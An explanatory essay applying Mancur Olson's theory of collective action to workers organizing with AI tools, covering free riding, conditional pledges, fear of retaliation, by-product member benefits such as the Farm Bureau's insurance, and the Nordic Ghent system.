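# Organizing large populations who use AI: member-only benefits, federations, and competition from AI-staffed organizations

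## Why large groups fail to organize, and why AI raises the question again

A collective action problem arises when many people would all gain from a joint effort, but each does better by leaving the effort to the others. Workers who want higher wages face this problem, and so do farmers who want a tariff. In the best-known account of it, *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act on their common interest unless someone compels them or offers each a separate reward for taking part. Unions and civic associations got around the problem mostly by giving members benefits that outsiders could not have and by dividing the membership into local branches.

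The question has come up again in a dispute about who should control powerful AI. In the August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg proposes giving everyone a personal agent with superhuman abilities. He expects people with such agents to keep one another, companies and governments in check. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

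Some critics doubt that the agents would be in everyone's hands. The Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone* points out that a private corporation may strengthen its own position by handing out AI, even as its users become more capable. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) warns that gaps in power may open when some people have more or better agents than others. Even if everyone got an equally good agent on fair terms, coordination would still be difficult. Kulveit (2025) notes in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that a company can design its AIs to work together, while AIs that each serve a different person may struggle to.

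The lawyer example leaves out this difficulty because a litigant who wins a lawsuit keeps the winnings, and so has a strong reason to use the lawyer. In a successful wage campaign, every worker gets the raise, including those who contributed nothing. A brilliant adviser loyal to one worker would have to point out that this worker can get the raise without contributing.

So we should compare two ways of using the same technology. An *augmented population* is a large number of separate people whom AI tools make more capable but who still decide for themselves. An *AI-staffed organization* works under one direction and has AI agents do most of its work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) gives an early picture of such an organization, in which teams of agents, with a CEO agent and a reporting tree, learn from rewards for the team's collective result. Shared rewards alone would not stop people from shirking.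 Olson noted that partners in a large firm hold back even though they split the earnings, because a partner who works harder does all the extra work but gets only a share of the extra earnings. An agent whose only reward is the team's result has no such reason to hold back.

### Olson's terms

A *collective good* is a benefit that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once any member has it. The same good can be collective for one group and private for another. In Olson's example, a parade is a collective good for people whose windows overlook the route but a private good for those who must buy a seat in the stands. Higher wages across a workplace are a collective good for the people who work there. *Free riding* is enjoying a collective good while leaving others to provide it.

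A *latent group* is one so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to anyone else. It has the capacity to act, but the common benefit alone gives no member a reason to start. The group can be moved to act by a *selective incentive*, which is a reward that only contributors get or a penalty that only non-contributors suffer. According to Olson, the reward or penalty must outweigh the member's share of the cost in that member's eyes.

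Olson later compared selective incentives to the taxes that let governments pay for public goods, in a dictionary of economics entry titled *collective action* (Olson 2008). He also mentioned "federal" groups, which consist of many small groups and can therefore use social pressure. A *federated association* is a membership organization of this kind, with local branches that send representatives to regional and national levels.

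### When a member contributes

Olson stated the problem in symbols. Let T be the amount of the collective good that the group obtains, V_g its value to the whole group, and C its cost. Let F_i be the fraction of the group's gain that goes to member i. A member who acts alone and pays the bill comes out ahead by

A_i = F_i × V_g − C.

Such a member will keep spending as long as

F_i × dV_g/dT > dC/dT,

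that is, as long as the member's share of the group's gain from a little more effort exceeds what that effort costs the member. The group as a whole would do best to continue until dV_g/dT = dC/dT, with no fraction in front. Since F_i is less than one, the individual stops too soon, and in a big group F_i is so small that the individual never begins. Whether a member would ever pay for the good alone depends on the totals: F_i has to be greater than C/V_g, which means that the member's own share of the benefit must exceed the entire cost.

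Suppose 100,000 workers campaign for a raise worth $2,000 to each of them, or $200 million in all. If every worker pays $600, the campaign has $60 million to spend and a 60% chance of winning. This is a good bet for the group, because each worker pays $600 for an expected gain of 0.6 × $2,000 = $1,200.

Suppose one worker is deciding whether to send in the $600, and the chance of winning rises in proportion to the money raised. One payment then raises that chance by 0.6/100,000, or 0.000006. The increase is worth 0.000006 × $200 million = $1,200 to the group, twice the payment, but only 0.000006 × $2,000 = 1.2 cents to the worker who paid. The rest goes to colleagues. The worker would break even only if victory were worth $100 million to them personally.

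This result depends partly on the proportional assumption. A campaign might instead need a fixed sum, and one worker's payment could then decide whether it reaches that sum. But a worker who put the odds of that at one in a thousand, which is generous in a group of this size, would still be paying $600 for an expected return of $2.

Olson argued that a person who stops paying dues has no reason to fear that others will follow, because one lapsed payer adds nothing noticeable to anyone else's burden. He was answering the common objection that a sensible person will pay because the campaign would collapse if everyone stopped. He compared the dues payer to a small firm in a competitive market. All the firms would gain if each produced less and the price rose, but no small firm cuts its own output, because the price would be about the same whatever it did.

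A more serious objection is that people are not so selfish. Olson granted that altruists might act together, and he thought his theory was of little use for studying religious and philanthropic groups. On raising money, he pointed out that no modern state has managed to live on voluntary gifts, even with the help of patriotism, a common culture and the need for law and order. This is good evidence that sentiment rarely pays for anything large and permanent. It is weaker evidence about a single campaign, to which some workers will certainly give out of loyalty or anger. The 1.2 cents is best read as a measure of how much those other motives have to make up, not as a forecast that nobody will pay.

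### Small, intermediate and latent groups

The gap they have to make up depends on how many people share the stake. Suppose the same $200 million would go to a handful of firms, one of which would get $120 million. That firm expects 0.6 × $120 million = $72 million from a campaign that costs $60 million, so it could pay for the whole campaign itself and still gain. Olson called a group with at least one such member *privileged*. Such a group will probably get its collective good, though seldom as much as would be best for the group. The smaller firms will ride free on the largest, which Olson described as the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

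If ten equal firms each have $20 million at stake, none will pay alone, because a $6 million contribution brings the firm that makes it only $1.2 million in expected gain. But each firm can see whether the others pay. If one keeps its $6 million, the chance of winning drops from 60% to 54%, and each of the other nine loses $1.2 million in expectation. They may stop paying in response, and then the firm that held back has given up an expected $12 million to save $6 million. Knowing this, it might pay, or it might gamble that the others will keep paying. Olson called such groups *intermediate* and held that theory cannot determine the outcome.

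A group of 100,000 workers is a latent group because one person's default costs each colleague 1.2 cents, which is too little for anyone to react to.

The workers' employer, by contrast, keeps the full benefit of what it spends. If the campaign's defeat would save it $200 million, then spending $600 to lower the workers' chance of winning by 0.000006 brings it an expected $1,200. An organization under single control does not have to solve Olson's problem before it can act, whether people or AI agents do its work.

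Olson also cited a study by John James as evidence that small groups get more done. James found that in a large bank, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. This is weak evidence, since a bank may simply give decisions to small committees and discussions to large ones. Olson's point about shareholders is stronger. Thousands of small owners have the legal power to dismiss a bad management but rarely use it, because an owner who led the revolt would do the work and the others would collect most of the gain.

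### What cheaper communication changes

Free riding is only one of the things that keep a large group from acting. Its members may also disagree about what they want. This is a separate problem, because Olson's argument about free riding holds even when a group is unanimous about its goal and how to reach it. Members who agree and are willing to pay still have to coordinate by finding one another, settling on a plan, collecting the money and keeping the books. David Hume, whom Olson quotes, saw that two neighbors can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot. He attributed this both to the difficulty of coordinating so complicated a plan among a thousand people and to free riding, since each looks for a pretext to leave the trouble and expense to the rest.

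Faster communication directly reduces the work of coordinating a group. In a simple model from *Avalon-M1*, each line of communication takes a fraction c of a member's time, so n members who all talk to one another each spend c(n − 1) of their time on it. If they communicate through a reporting tree instead, the average is 2c(n − 1)/n, which never exceeds 2c. With c at 1%, a hundred members who all talk to one another would spend 99% of their time talking, compared with about 2% in a tree. AI can lower c for a union as well as for a company by drafting, translating, summarizing and scheduling. Teams of machines also need to coordinate. Those in *Avalon-M1* did best when small teams spent 5–15% of their working time on coordination and large teams spent 15–20%.

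AI has a mixed effect on disagreement within a group. An organizer with AI tools can ask 100,000 people what they want and have a readable summary the same day, but the summary may show that older workers want pensions and younger ones want cash. Meta's essay treats the diversity of people's values as a reason to give each person an agent, but a campaign has to negotiate a compromise among those values.

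Making campaigns cheaper hardly affects free riding. Suppose AI cut the cost of the workers' campaign to a hundredth, from $60 million to $600,000, with the same 60% chance of winning. Each worker's share would be $6, and paying it would still bring that worker only 1.2 cents. A selfish worker would have reason to pay only if the whole campaign cost less than $1,200, a fifty-thousandth of the original figure. People part with $6 more easily than with $600, so a cheaper campaign needs less goodwill. That is a real gain, but the campaign still depends on goodwill because the selfish incentive to pay hasn't changed.

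History fits this reading reasonably well. Adam Smith observed that townspeople organized more easily than country people, who were scattered over long distances. Olson attributed part of the difference to poor transport and communication, and thought rural people in rich countries today were at far less of a disadvantage. Yet even though American farmers have telephones and good roads, their organizations still get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that farmers receive from associated cooperatives and insurance companies.

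*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental evidence on how group size affects cooperation among AI assistants. Three language models wrote strategies for a public goods game, some under instructions to favor the group and others under instructions to favor the user. Players either kept their stake or contributed it, and contributions were doubled and divided equally among all players. (The workers' campaign also offers a doubling, $1,200 to the group for each $600.) In a simulation of 512 users who tended to copy the setups of more successful peers, 40% ended up with group-minded assistants when the assistants played in groups of four, and the population achieved 65% of the possible range of welfare. In groups of 64, the figures were 11% and 4%. In a second game, which paid out only if half the players contributed,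 welfare was 57% in the smaller groups and 23% in the larger ones.

The simulations used small models at a low reasoning setting, and the players were anonymous and could not talk. The results therefore support only the conclusion that giving everyone an assistant does not by itself remove free riding. They did not test what assistants could achieve by negotiating with one another, and there is some reason for hope. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, recalls the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's criticism of Olson, that people who communicate and deal with each other repeatedly learn to reward those who reciprocate. This seems right for people who can tell who reciprocated, but it is much harder to see how it would work among 100,000 strangers unless they first divide into groups small enough for members to know one another.

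Assistants might also arrange conditional pledges, in which each worker promises $600 provided that enough others do the same. Olson considered conditional pledges and rejected them. If the rule requires 90,000 pledges, a worker's pledge matters only when exactly 89,999 others have signed, so each worker is still better off holding back and hoping that enough others sign. If the rule requires all 100,000, every signature matters, and any worker can block a net expected gain of $60 million and ask for a bribe. AI could speed up negotiation and make such pledges nearly free to set up and enforce, but workers would still have a reason to hold out.

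### The organizer's tasks

Selective incentives are Olson's way out, but they do not explain how an association begins. Notes on Russell Hardin's book *Collective Action* at adambrown.info make the point with the closed shop, a workplace that employs only union members: the union has to exist before it can have one. Somebody must put in the first money and work at a loss. After that the tasks come in roughly this order:

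1. Find out what keeps people from joining. Member-only benefits will not help much if the real trouble is that the members want different things.
2. Choose benefits that only members receive and that are worth more to them than their dues, $600 in the workers' case.
3. Where the law allows it, require everyone who benefits to pay.
4. Divide the membership into branches small enough for people to notice who takes part, and join the branches into a federation.
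5. Recruit and serve members at a cost the dues can cover, which is where AI should save the most.
6. Keep the members active and in control once AI does the office work.
7. Measure the result against an opponent whose staff is mostly AI and who has no members to persuade.
8. Secure *leverage*, the ability to withhold something the opponent needs. A well-run association without it can still lose.

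## Finding out what keeps people from joining

Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 workers have joined the campaign, and the organizer wants to know what is stopping the rest. Some may be free riding. Some would pay if they believed enough colleagues would pay too, and some are afraid the employer would retaliate. Others may be willing to join, but nobody has asked them.

The organizer needs to know which obstacle matters most, because a remedy for one can make another worse. A public list of members reassures people who doubt that anyone else will join, but it frightens people who expect retaliation. Asking workers why they stay out is unreliable, since few will admit to free riding and frightened people have good reason to hide their fear. A better method is to change one thing at a time, such as the dues, the secrecy of membership or who asks people to join, for a randomly chosen group and see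 whether a larger share of them join than of everyone else.

### Testing for free riding

Economists study free riding in the laboratory with public goods games. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Students could keep their tokens or put them into a common project, and each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Each contributed token earned the group 1.6 tokens but returned only 0.4 to the contributor. If all four students gave everything, each finished the round with 32 tokens. A student who kept everything while the other three gave everything finished with 44.

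A selfish student would give nothing in this game, whatever the others did. But Fehr and Gächter report that in 12 earlier experiments of this kind, people began by contributing 40–60% of their tokens on average. By the final round, 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing.

*Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) examines why contributions decay. With real money at stake, 140 students stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. Of these students, 55% gave more when the others gave more, 23% gave nothing in any case, 12% matched the others only up to a point, and 10% fitted no pattern. The same students also played ten rounds with changing partners, and contributions fell in all six sessions.

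Contributions can decline this way even without committed free riders. Most people who match others give a little less than they expect the others to give, so the average falls and expectations fall with it. If everyone gave 80% of the previous round's average, a group that started at 10 tokens each would be giving 1.3 each by the tenth round. So a worker who stops paying dues after six months may be reacting to colleagues who fell behind on theirs. The sign of a real free rider is refusing to pay even when most colleagues have visibly paid, membership is safe and someone has asked in person.

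Contributions also depend on whether members can punish those who hold back. In half the rounds of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, students could see what each group member had given and could pay to fine one another. Each penalty point cut the target's earnings for the round by a tenth. The first point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. Selfish players would never spend money on this, but many students did, and they fined members more heavily the further they fell below the group's average contribution. In groups whose membership changed every round, average contributions were 11.5 tokens with fines and 3.7 without. In groups that stayed together, the averages were 17.0 with fines and 7.5 without, and 82.5% of the students in these groups gave all their tokens in the last round with fines.

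Fines can raise contributions and still leave a group worse off, because both the punisher and the punished lose money. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay and Rand, 2025) varied 14 features of a public goods game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on players' payoffs ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss.

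These experiments make cooperation much easier than a mass campaign does. A student got back 40% of each contribution, while a worker who pays $600 gets back 1.2 cents, or 0.002%. Each student also had only three other people to watch. AI could restore some of that visibility by telling each work crew what share of its members have paid, which should appeal to people who match others. Publishing the names of those who have paid would also invite social pressure. During the British miners' strike of 1984, communities expelled strikebreakers from football teams, bands and choirs. But an employer could use the published names to fire people who paid, so an organizer should start with percentages.

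### When a few people can pay for everyone

Olson expected large groups to be worse than small ones at providing collective goods. Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), replied that this depends on how a good's cost changes with the number of people who enjoy it. A good has *jointness of supply* if it costs the same however many people benefit. A tax loophole has a lot of it, because the lobbying may cost the same whether one company benefits or a thousand do. Shared computer terminals have none, since a department of a hundred needs ten times as many as a department of ten.

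When the cost is fixed, additional beneficiaries do not weaken anyone's reason to contribute. A worker who pays $600 gets back the same 1.2 cents whether 100,000 workers or a million would receive the raise. The larger group also has an advantage because it contains more people with unusual motives or resources. Suppose one person in a hundred is willing and able to supply some good alone. The chance that a group of n people includes at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for a group of 10, 63% for a group of 100 and almost 100% for a group of 1,000.

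The same reasoning applies when several people have to share the cost. Oliver and Marwell imagine computer users raising $125 for a software package, when each is willing to give $5 on average. If all the users were willing to give the same amount, 25 of them would have to contribute. If some are moderately more generous than others, the 15 most generous can cover the cost in a group of 100, the top 9 in a group of 1,000, and the top 7 in a group of 10,000.

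This makes cheaper campaigning more valuable than it first appeared. If AI cut the cost of the workers' campaign to $600,000, 1,000 workers could fund it at $600 each, even if the other 99,000 paid nothing. The thousand would still need some motive besides money, since each would get back only $1.20. But the organizer would need to persuade only one worker in a hundred, instead of all of them.

Oliver and Marwell emphasize how hard it is to find these large contributors. Five people in a large city might each be willing to give $1 million to a geology museum, but if social ties were random, they would probably never meet. AI is well suited to this search because it could go through thousands of conversations with workers, pick out those who offer to do something or have led a group before, and introduce them to one another if they agree. But a strike or a union election takes large numbers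 of people, so a thousand enthusiasts are not enough, however much they give.

### Doubt that others will join

In campaigns that do need large numbers of people, a committed minority has a different role, which is to get others to join. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira found in *A Theory of the Critical Mass* that such a minority sometimes provides the good for everybody and sometimes makes the early contributions that make it worthwhile for many others to join. The second is more likely when each contribution adds more than the one before. This is often true of a union, because 5% of a workforce can win very little but 60% may win a contract.

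*Uncertainty, bias and the institution bootstrapping problem* (Anagnou, Salge and Lewis, 2025) uses a simulation to show why institutions are hard to start. Each of the 20 simulated members gives up one unit by contributing, while a member who shirks expects to lose a quarter of a unit for every member who monitors the others. A member therefore does better by shirking until there are more than four monitors, so the first people to join end up worse off. When members misjudged the penalty by varying amounts, the institution needed fewer cooperators to get going, even though the errors averaged out. If people behave similarly, an AI dashboard that shows everyone the same exact count of members could make an early campaign harder to start.

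*Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether expecting a crowd brings people out, in a study of 1,234 students before Hong Kong's pro-democracy march of July 1, 2016. A week before the march, the researchers asked the students whether they planned to go and what share of the other students in the study they thought planned to. The true figure was 17%, including those who were unsure but leaning toward going. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure.

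Among students who had guessed too low, the figure raised expectations of turnout and reduced attendance. Of the 585 who received it, 8 marched, compared with 10 of the 288 who did not receive it. Among those who had guessed too high, the figure lowered expectations and raised attendance, with 18 of 248 marching compared with 1 of 113. This is what free riding predicts and the opposite of what a critical-mass account predicts. Free riding may not have been the only motive, since the students also thought that a bigger march was more likely to bring a crackdown. The result rests on only 37 marchers. Cantoni and colleagues expect it to apply mainly to long-running movements under governments that tolerate some protest, and think a one-time uprising might well attract people by its size.

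A second experiment shows that it matters who else takes part. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) offered some students HK$350 to help estimate the size of the crowd at the 2017 march. The offer raised their attendance by about 10 percentage points. It was not repeated in 2018, but students who had received it the year before were still more likely to march if at least half of the study participants in their own subject and year had also received it. Where three-quarters had, the increase was about 8 points. In these groups, students also made more politically active friends, and more than 40% of those who planned to march did.

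The two results are compatible. A large turnout of strangers can make one more person seem unnecessary, while friends who are going make the event more enjoyable and easier to arrange. An organizer can recognize doubt when a worker refuses to join alone but agrees to join if particular colleagues do. Telling that worker that eight of the twelve people on the shift have signed may do more good than saying that 60,000 strangers have. AI can keep those local counts current, and the organizer can test both messages before relying on either.

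### Pledges that depend on other pledges

The conditional pledges that Olson rejected as a cure for free riding address this doubt, because nobody loses money if the attempt fails. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a filmmaker whose supporters pay into a fund that releases the money only if it reaches $20,000 by a deadline. Pamela Oliver's overview, *Research: Critical Mass Theory*, recommends such contracts for campaigns in which early contributions achieve little.

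Conditional promises are also more powerful than unconditional ones. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), they can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each gain by betraying the other, while unconditional promises cannot. They are harder to construct because they commit a person to more complicated behavior. AI assistants could handle much of that complexity. For example, a worker might promise to pay if eight of the twelve people on the shift and half the plant pay, and software could work out which promises can take effect together.

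Dividing the pledge by crew does little to reduce free riding, though. Suppose a crew's pledges take effect only if eight of its twelve members sign, and each of the other eleven signs with a probability of 60%. The remaining worker then has about a 24% chance of casting the deciding signature, far higher than under a pledge that covers the whole workforce. But the deciding signature brings in only eight payments of $600, which together raise that worker's expected gain by 9.6 cents. That gives a purely selfish worker no good reason to sign, though people who want to do their part if others do still have one.

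The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying a bonus to everyone who pledged if the campaign fails to reach its target, an idea that *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) mentions as a forerunner of its own. Let p be a worker's estimate of the chance that the campaign reaches its target without their pledge. If we ignore the tiny chance of being decisive, signing costs an expected $600 × p and earns an expected (1 − p) × b, where b is the bonus. The bonus must therefore exceed

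b = 600p/(1 − p).

At p = 10% that is about $67, and at p = 50% it is $600. The bonus is cheapest when workers expect failure, and it motivates them less as success becomes likely. Somebody also has to guarantee the money, and paying $67 to each of 80,000 signers if the effort failed would cost more than $5 million.

### Fear of retaliation

People who are afraid give different answers in public and in private. Cantoni and colleagues measured the difference with a *list experiment*, which asks people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Comparing answers to lists with and without a sensitive statement gives an estimate of how many people agree with it. When asked directly, 22% of students said they supported violence in pursuit of Hong Kong's political rights, but the list estimate was about 39%. For independence, 47% said they supported it when asked directly,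 and the list estimate was not significantly different. An organizer could use the same method to estimate how many people want a union. An estimate well above the share who say so directly would suggest that fear keeps people from joining, while a small gap would suggest looking for other reasons.

Workers can have good reason to be afraid of joining a union. In *U.S. employers spend more than $1.5 billion annually on union avoidance*, Poydock, Wiggin and McNicholas (2026) write that employers who suspect organizing often illegally fire union supporters. They face no financial penalty, the cases take months or years, and the firings scare other workers. The Economic Policy Institute, which published the report, campaigns for stronger union rights, but the incentive for employers is clear.

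A conditional pledge can protect people's names as well as their money. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* describes a contract that keeps signatures private until enough people have signed, then publishes them all together. In its example of an open letter at a university, the organizers destroy the letter and the signatures if too few people sign. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* cites a supporting experiment by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht. People were less willing to express controversial views when their names were attached, and their willingness to have a vote revealed depended on how many other voters agreed with them.

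US workers already need signatures from at least 30% of a proposed bargaining unit to petition for a union election. AI could check that signers work there, count them by department and release the names only when an agreed threshold is reached. But whoever runs the system could leak the list, and workers would be foolish to trust an assistant that their employer supplies. Keeping the list secret also does not protect people whom an employer can identify in other ways, such as by monitoring their messages. The safest design gives no single person or company access to the names before the threshold is met.

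### People nobody has asked

Poydock and colleagues cite a 2019 report's estimate that more than 50 million nonunion workers in the United States would join a union. Unions represented 16.5 million workers in 2025. If the estimate is even roughly right, lack of interest does not explain why so few workers have a union.

Saying yes to the survey is much weaker evidence about free riding, since free riders want the collective good too. Workers at a nonunion workplace have no union contract to free ride on, and saying yes commits them to nothing. Whether they would free ride becomes clear later, when the union has won a raise that they can get without paying dues.

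Stated willingness also overstates how many people will act. In the first Hong Kong experiment, 17% planned to march and 3% did, although that year's march was smaller than the students had expected. If the same share of the 50 million followed through, about 9 million would join. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but 9 million more people would still increase the number of workers whom unions represent by more than half.

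Poydock and colleagues blame labor law and employers for the gap, but the estimate would be the same if most of the 50 million had never met an organizer. Research on voting suggests that a personal request matters a great deal. Cantoni and colleagues cite findings that imply that, among people who would otherwise not have voted, 1% vote after a mailing and 15.6% after a home visit. Joining a union is a bigger commitment than voting, so requests to join would probably have a smaller effect.

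If workers join readily when a colleague asks them, with no change in dues, secrecy or the number of members, they had stayed out because nobody had asked. AI can compare the staff list with the record of conversations, find the departments that no one has visited, and suggest a coworker who shares a shift or a language. The organizer can test whether a request from an AI works more like a letter or a visit by randomly assigning workers to hear from a colleague, an AI, or nobody for the time being.

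| Obstacle | Sign | What AI could do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Still refuses when most colleagues have paid, joining is safe and someone has asked | Show each crew what share has paid; find the few who will give a lot | Naming people who have not paid also exposes those who have |
| Doubt that others will join | Refuses alone, but agrees if particular colleagues join | Keep local counts; match conditional pledges | News of a large turnout can keep people away |
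| Fear of retaliation | Supports the union in private but not openly | Hold names back until enough people have signed | Leaks, or an assistant that the employer controls |
| Nobody has asked | Joins at the first personal request | Find people without a contact and suggest a coworker | Automated requests may work no better than a mailing |

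## Choosing benefits that only members receive

To win over the free riders, the association has to sell them something other than the raise. Olson explained large pressure groups this way in his *by-product theory*. People join for a private service, and what they pay above its cost funds the common cause. He likened this to a tied sale, in which a customer who wants one product has to buy another with it.

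An organization that only lobbies has no separate benefit to offer its members. Olson therefore expected every large economic lobby to have some other function, and his most detailed example is the American Farm Bureau Federation. From 1914 the US government helped pay for county agents, who taught farmers better methods. Many states would fund an agent only if the county's farmers formed an association, and members of these "farm bureaus" normally got priority for the agent's help. Membership reached 466,000 in 1921. Then critics attacked the use of public money to support a lobby, a new agreement restricted what agents could do for the bureaus, and nonmembers found it easier to get an agent's help. By 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000, although the federation had helped pass laws that farmers liked.

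The bureau in Illinois found a replacement for the county agent in a group of insurance and farm-supply companies that it controlled. Its casualty insurers sold only to people who were or would become members, and its supply companies generally paid their rebates only to members. For many farmers, the rebates were worth more than the dues. In 1925 Illinois had a tenth fewer members than Iowa, the most comparable state, but by 1933 it had twice as many. Other states copied the system, and from 1953 the federation had more than 1.5 million members.

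The national decline is ambiguous evidence because the 1920s were a bad decade for farmers, who might have stopped paying dues anyway. Comparing Illinois with Iowa gives better evidence, since both states went through the same slump. Olson relied heavily on his own interviews, and the federation's research director told him that parts of his account were mistaken or misleading. Even so, it is hard to think of a political reason why farmers in one state would have joined so much more readily than farmers in the other.

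### Five kinds of benefit

Insurance accounted for much of the bureau's appeal to members in Illinois. One of its companies had 337,000 policies in force, more than the number of farmers in the state. Policies are easy to withhold from nonmembers, and a large membership spreads the risk. AI can process claims more cheaply, but the insurer still needs enough money to pay them.

Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for legal defense. In the mid-20th century, a doctor accused of malpractice needed other doctors as expert witnesses, and local medical societies supplied them to members. One doctor who founded a cooperative hospital lost his membership, and with it both the witnesses and his malpractice insurance. The benefit also carried a threat, because patients who sued a nonmember had no trouble finding society members to testify, according to the economist Reuben Kessel,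 whom Olson quotes. The benefit was valuable because colleagues' testimony is much scarcer than legal knowledge, and an AI system that writes excellent briefs does not replace that testimony.

Discounts are a simpler benefit to offer. *Monopolistic Competition and Public Good Provision with By‐Product Firms* gives the example of AARP, an organization for older Americans, which sells memberships that include a magazine and group discounts and uses the profits to lobby on Medicare and Social Security. An organization only needs enough customers to bargain for a discount, so anyone else with many customers can offer one too.

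The American Medical Association also sold information. In a Michigan survey, 89% of doctors received its journal and 70% read a state society's journal, but fewer than 30% read any other kind of medical literature. The journal was also the association's largest source of income. Olson thought that university professors had no comparable lobby because independent learned societies published their journals and ran their conferences. A professor could get the information without joining the American Association of University Professors, which had 66,645 members in 1965. Many associations now face the same problem because people can get information from AI without joining.

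The last kind of benefit is standing among one's peers. The Grange, the first large American farm organization, lost most of its members within about a decade but survived as a mainly social club. Standing matters in unions too. Kjellberg (2025), in *Changes in union density in the Nordic countries*, notes that colleagues may disapprove of people who stay out of a strong workplace union. He cites a Danish study by Ibsen and colleagues, who estimated that the custom of joining sustains itself once *union density*, the share of employees who belong to a union, reaches somewhere between 45% and 65%. Standing is therefore a poor benefit for a new association, which can offer much of it only after recruiting about half the workforce.

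### What the service has to be worth

Olson put the condition for a successful tied sale in a footnote. Let v be what the service is worth to a member, c what it costs to supply, and d the member's contribution to the common cause. A selfish person joins only if

v − c > d.

In the workers' campaign, d is $600. Suppose the association also offers help with pay disputes, which costs $200 per member. It must charge $800 to cover both, so the help has to be worth more than $800 to each worker, and few services are worth that much to someone on an ordinary wage.

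Suppose AI cuts both costs to a tenth. The service then costs $20 and the campaign needs $60 from each worker, so the service only has to be worth a little over $80 to a worker. A much larger share of the workforce would pay that for a year of good advice. If nothing else changed, AI would make by-product funding far easier.

But if a company that sells a general AI assistant offers the same help for $20, a worker will not pay the association $80 for it, even if the help is worth that much or more to them. The association has to match the $20 price, which just covers its cost and leaves nothing for the campaign.

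The condition therefore needs the rival's price, p. Let a be the extra amount that the association's version is worth to the worker. The association can charge at most p + a, and it can fund the campaign only if

p + a − c > d.

When the rival has the same costs and sells at cost, p equals c and the condition becomes a > d, which means the association's version must be better than the rival's by more than the whole campaign contribution. This was also true before AI. If a law firm had sold help with pay disputes for $200, the association would have needed an advantage of more than $600. AI helps in one respect, since the advantage now has to exceed only $60. But the AI company can serve 100,000 workers next week, whereas a law firm had to hire lawyers before it could compete for them.

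### Why competition does not always remove the surplus

Olson conceded that an organization in a perfectly competitive market would have no profit to spend on lobbying. Pecorino (2001), in *Can by-product lobbying firms compete?*, describes how others turned this into an objection to the whole theory. They argued that an ordinary company has no lobby to support, so it can always undercut an association that does. Pecorino examines the objection in a model of monopolistic competition, where each seller's product differs a little from the others, so a seller can charge slightly more than its rivals without losing every customer. In the textbook case, though, newcomers keep arriving until no profit is left, so the association also needs some advantage that newcomers cannot copy.

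Olson answered that politics and business can help each other. A lobby may win lower taxes for its business arm, and the lobby's good reputation may bring that business customers. Farm cooperatives, for example, received favorable tax treatment. The workers' association might likewise earn a reputation for fighting employers. A software company does not want that reputation because it also sells to employers.

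An association may also know its members better than a rival does. Mayer (2002), in *On the Efficiency of By-Product Lobbying*, argues that this knowledge lets it charge different members different prices and so raise more money. Suppose the service costs $200 per worker to supply, and half the 100,000 workers value it at $1,200 while the other half value it at $500. If the association charges everyone $500, it earns a surplus of $30 million. If it charges everyone $1,200, only half join and it earns $50 million. If it charges each worker what the service is worth to them, everyone joins and it earns $65 million, enough to pay for the original $60 million campaign. Dues that rise with pay are a crude version of this. The advantage may not last, because an AI company that handles a worker's messages and bills may soon know more about that worker than the association does.

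People can also have a reason to join an association if they want to influence what it asks for. In *Free Riders and Collective Action*, the economist George Stigler (1974) argued that many companies in an industry have substantial reasons to take part because their interests differ. A company that makes an unusual product might join so that the lobby does not forget it when negotiating a tariff. Night-shift workers, or a small craft whose pay scale the campaign might trade away, could have the same reason to join. The association can let only members vote on its demands. One vote among 100,000 is worth almost nothing, but a seat for the night shift on the bargaining committee might be worth quite a lot to those workers.

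A competing association that also supports the campaign could increase the total raised for it. In a model in *By-product lobbying with rival public goods* (Pecorino, 2010), organizations fund a public good from their profits, and having more of them leads to more of the good when the population stays the same. This doesn't apply to a competing company that spends its profits on something else.

### A national test of member benefits

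The Nordic countries show what happens when governments change the price of a benefit or let others supply it. Denmark, Finland and Sweden still have a *Ghent system*, in which workers decide whether to join a state-subsidized unemployment fund, usually one linked to a union. The system is named after the Belgian city that began to subsidize the unemployment funds of local unions in 1901.

Workers in all three countries can legally join a fund without joining the union, but many believe they must join both. Lindellee and Berglund (2022) report in *The Ghent system in transition* that unions collect the fees for nine of Sweden's 27 funds, and that it is sometimes unclear how much of the payment goes to the fund and how much to the union. Swedish law allows the funds to spend money only on unemployment benefits, so the unions gain members from the system but no surplus. We can therefore learn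 from the system whether a private benefit attracts members, but not whether it can also pay for a campaign.

Norway has a state scheme instead. In Kjellberg's latest figures, 79% of public employees in Norway and 78% in Sweden belong to a union. In the private sector, where people are more likely to lose their jobs, the figures are 38% and 64%. In hotels and restaurants, where staff come and go and unions struggle to recruit, Sweden's rate is more than double Norway's, at 38% compared with 16%.

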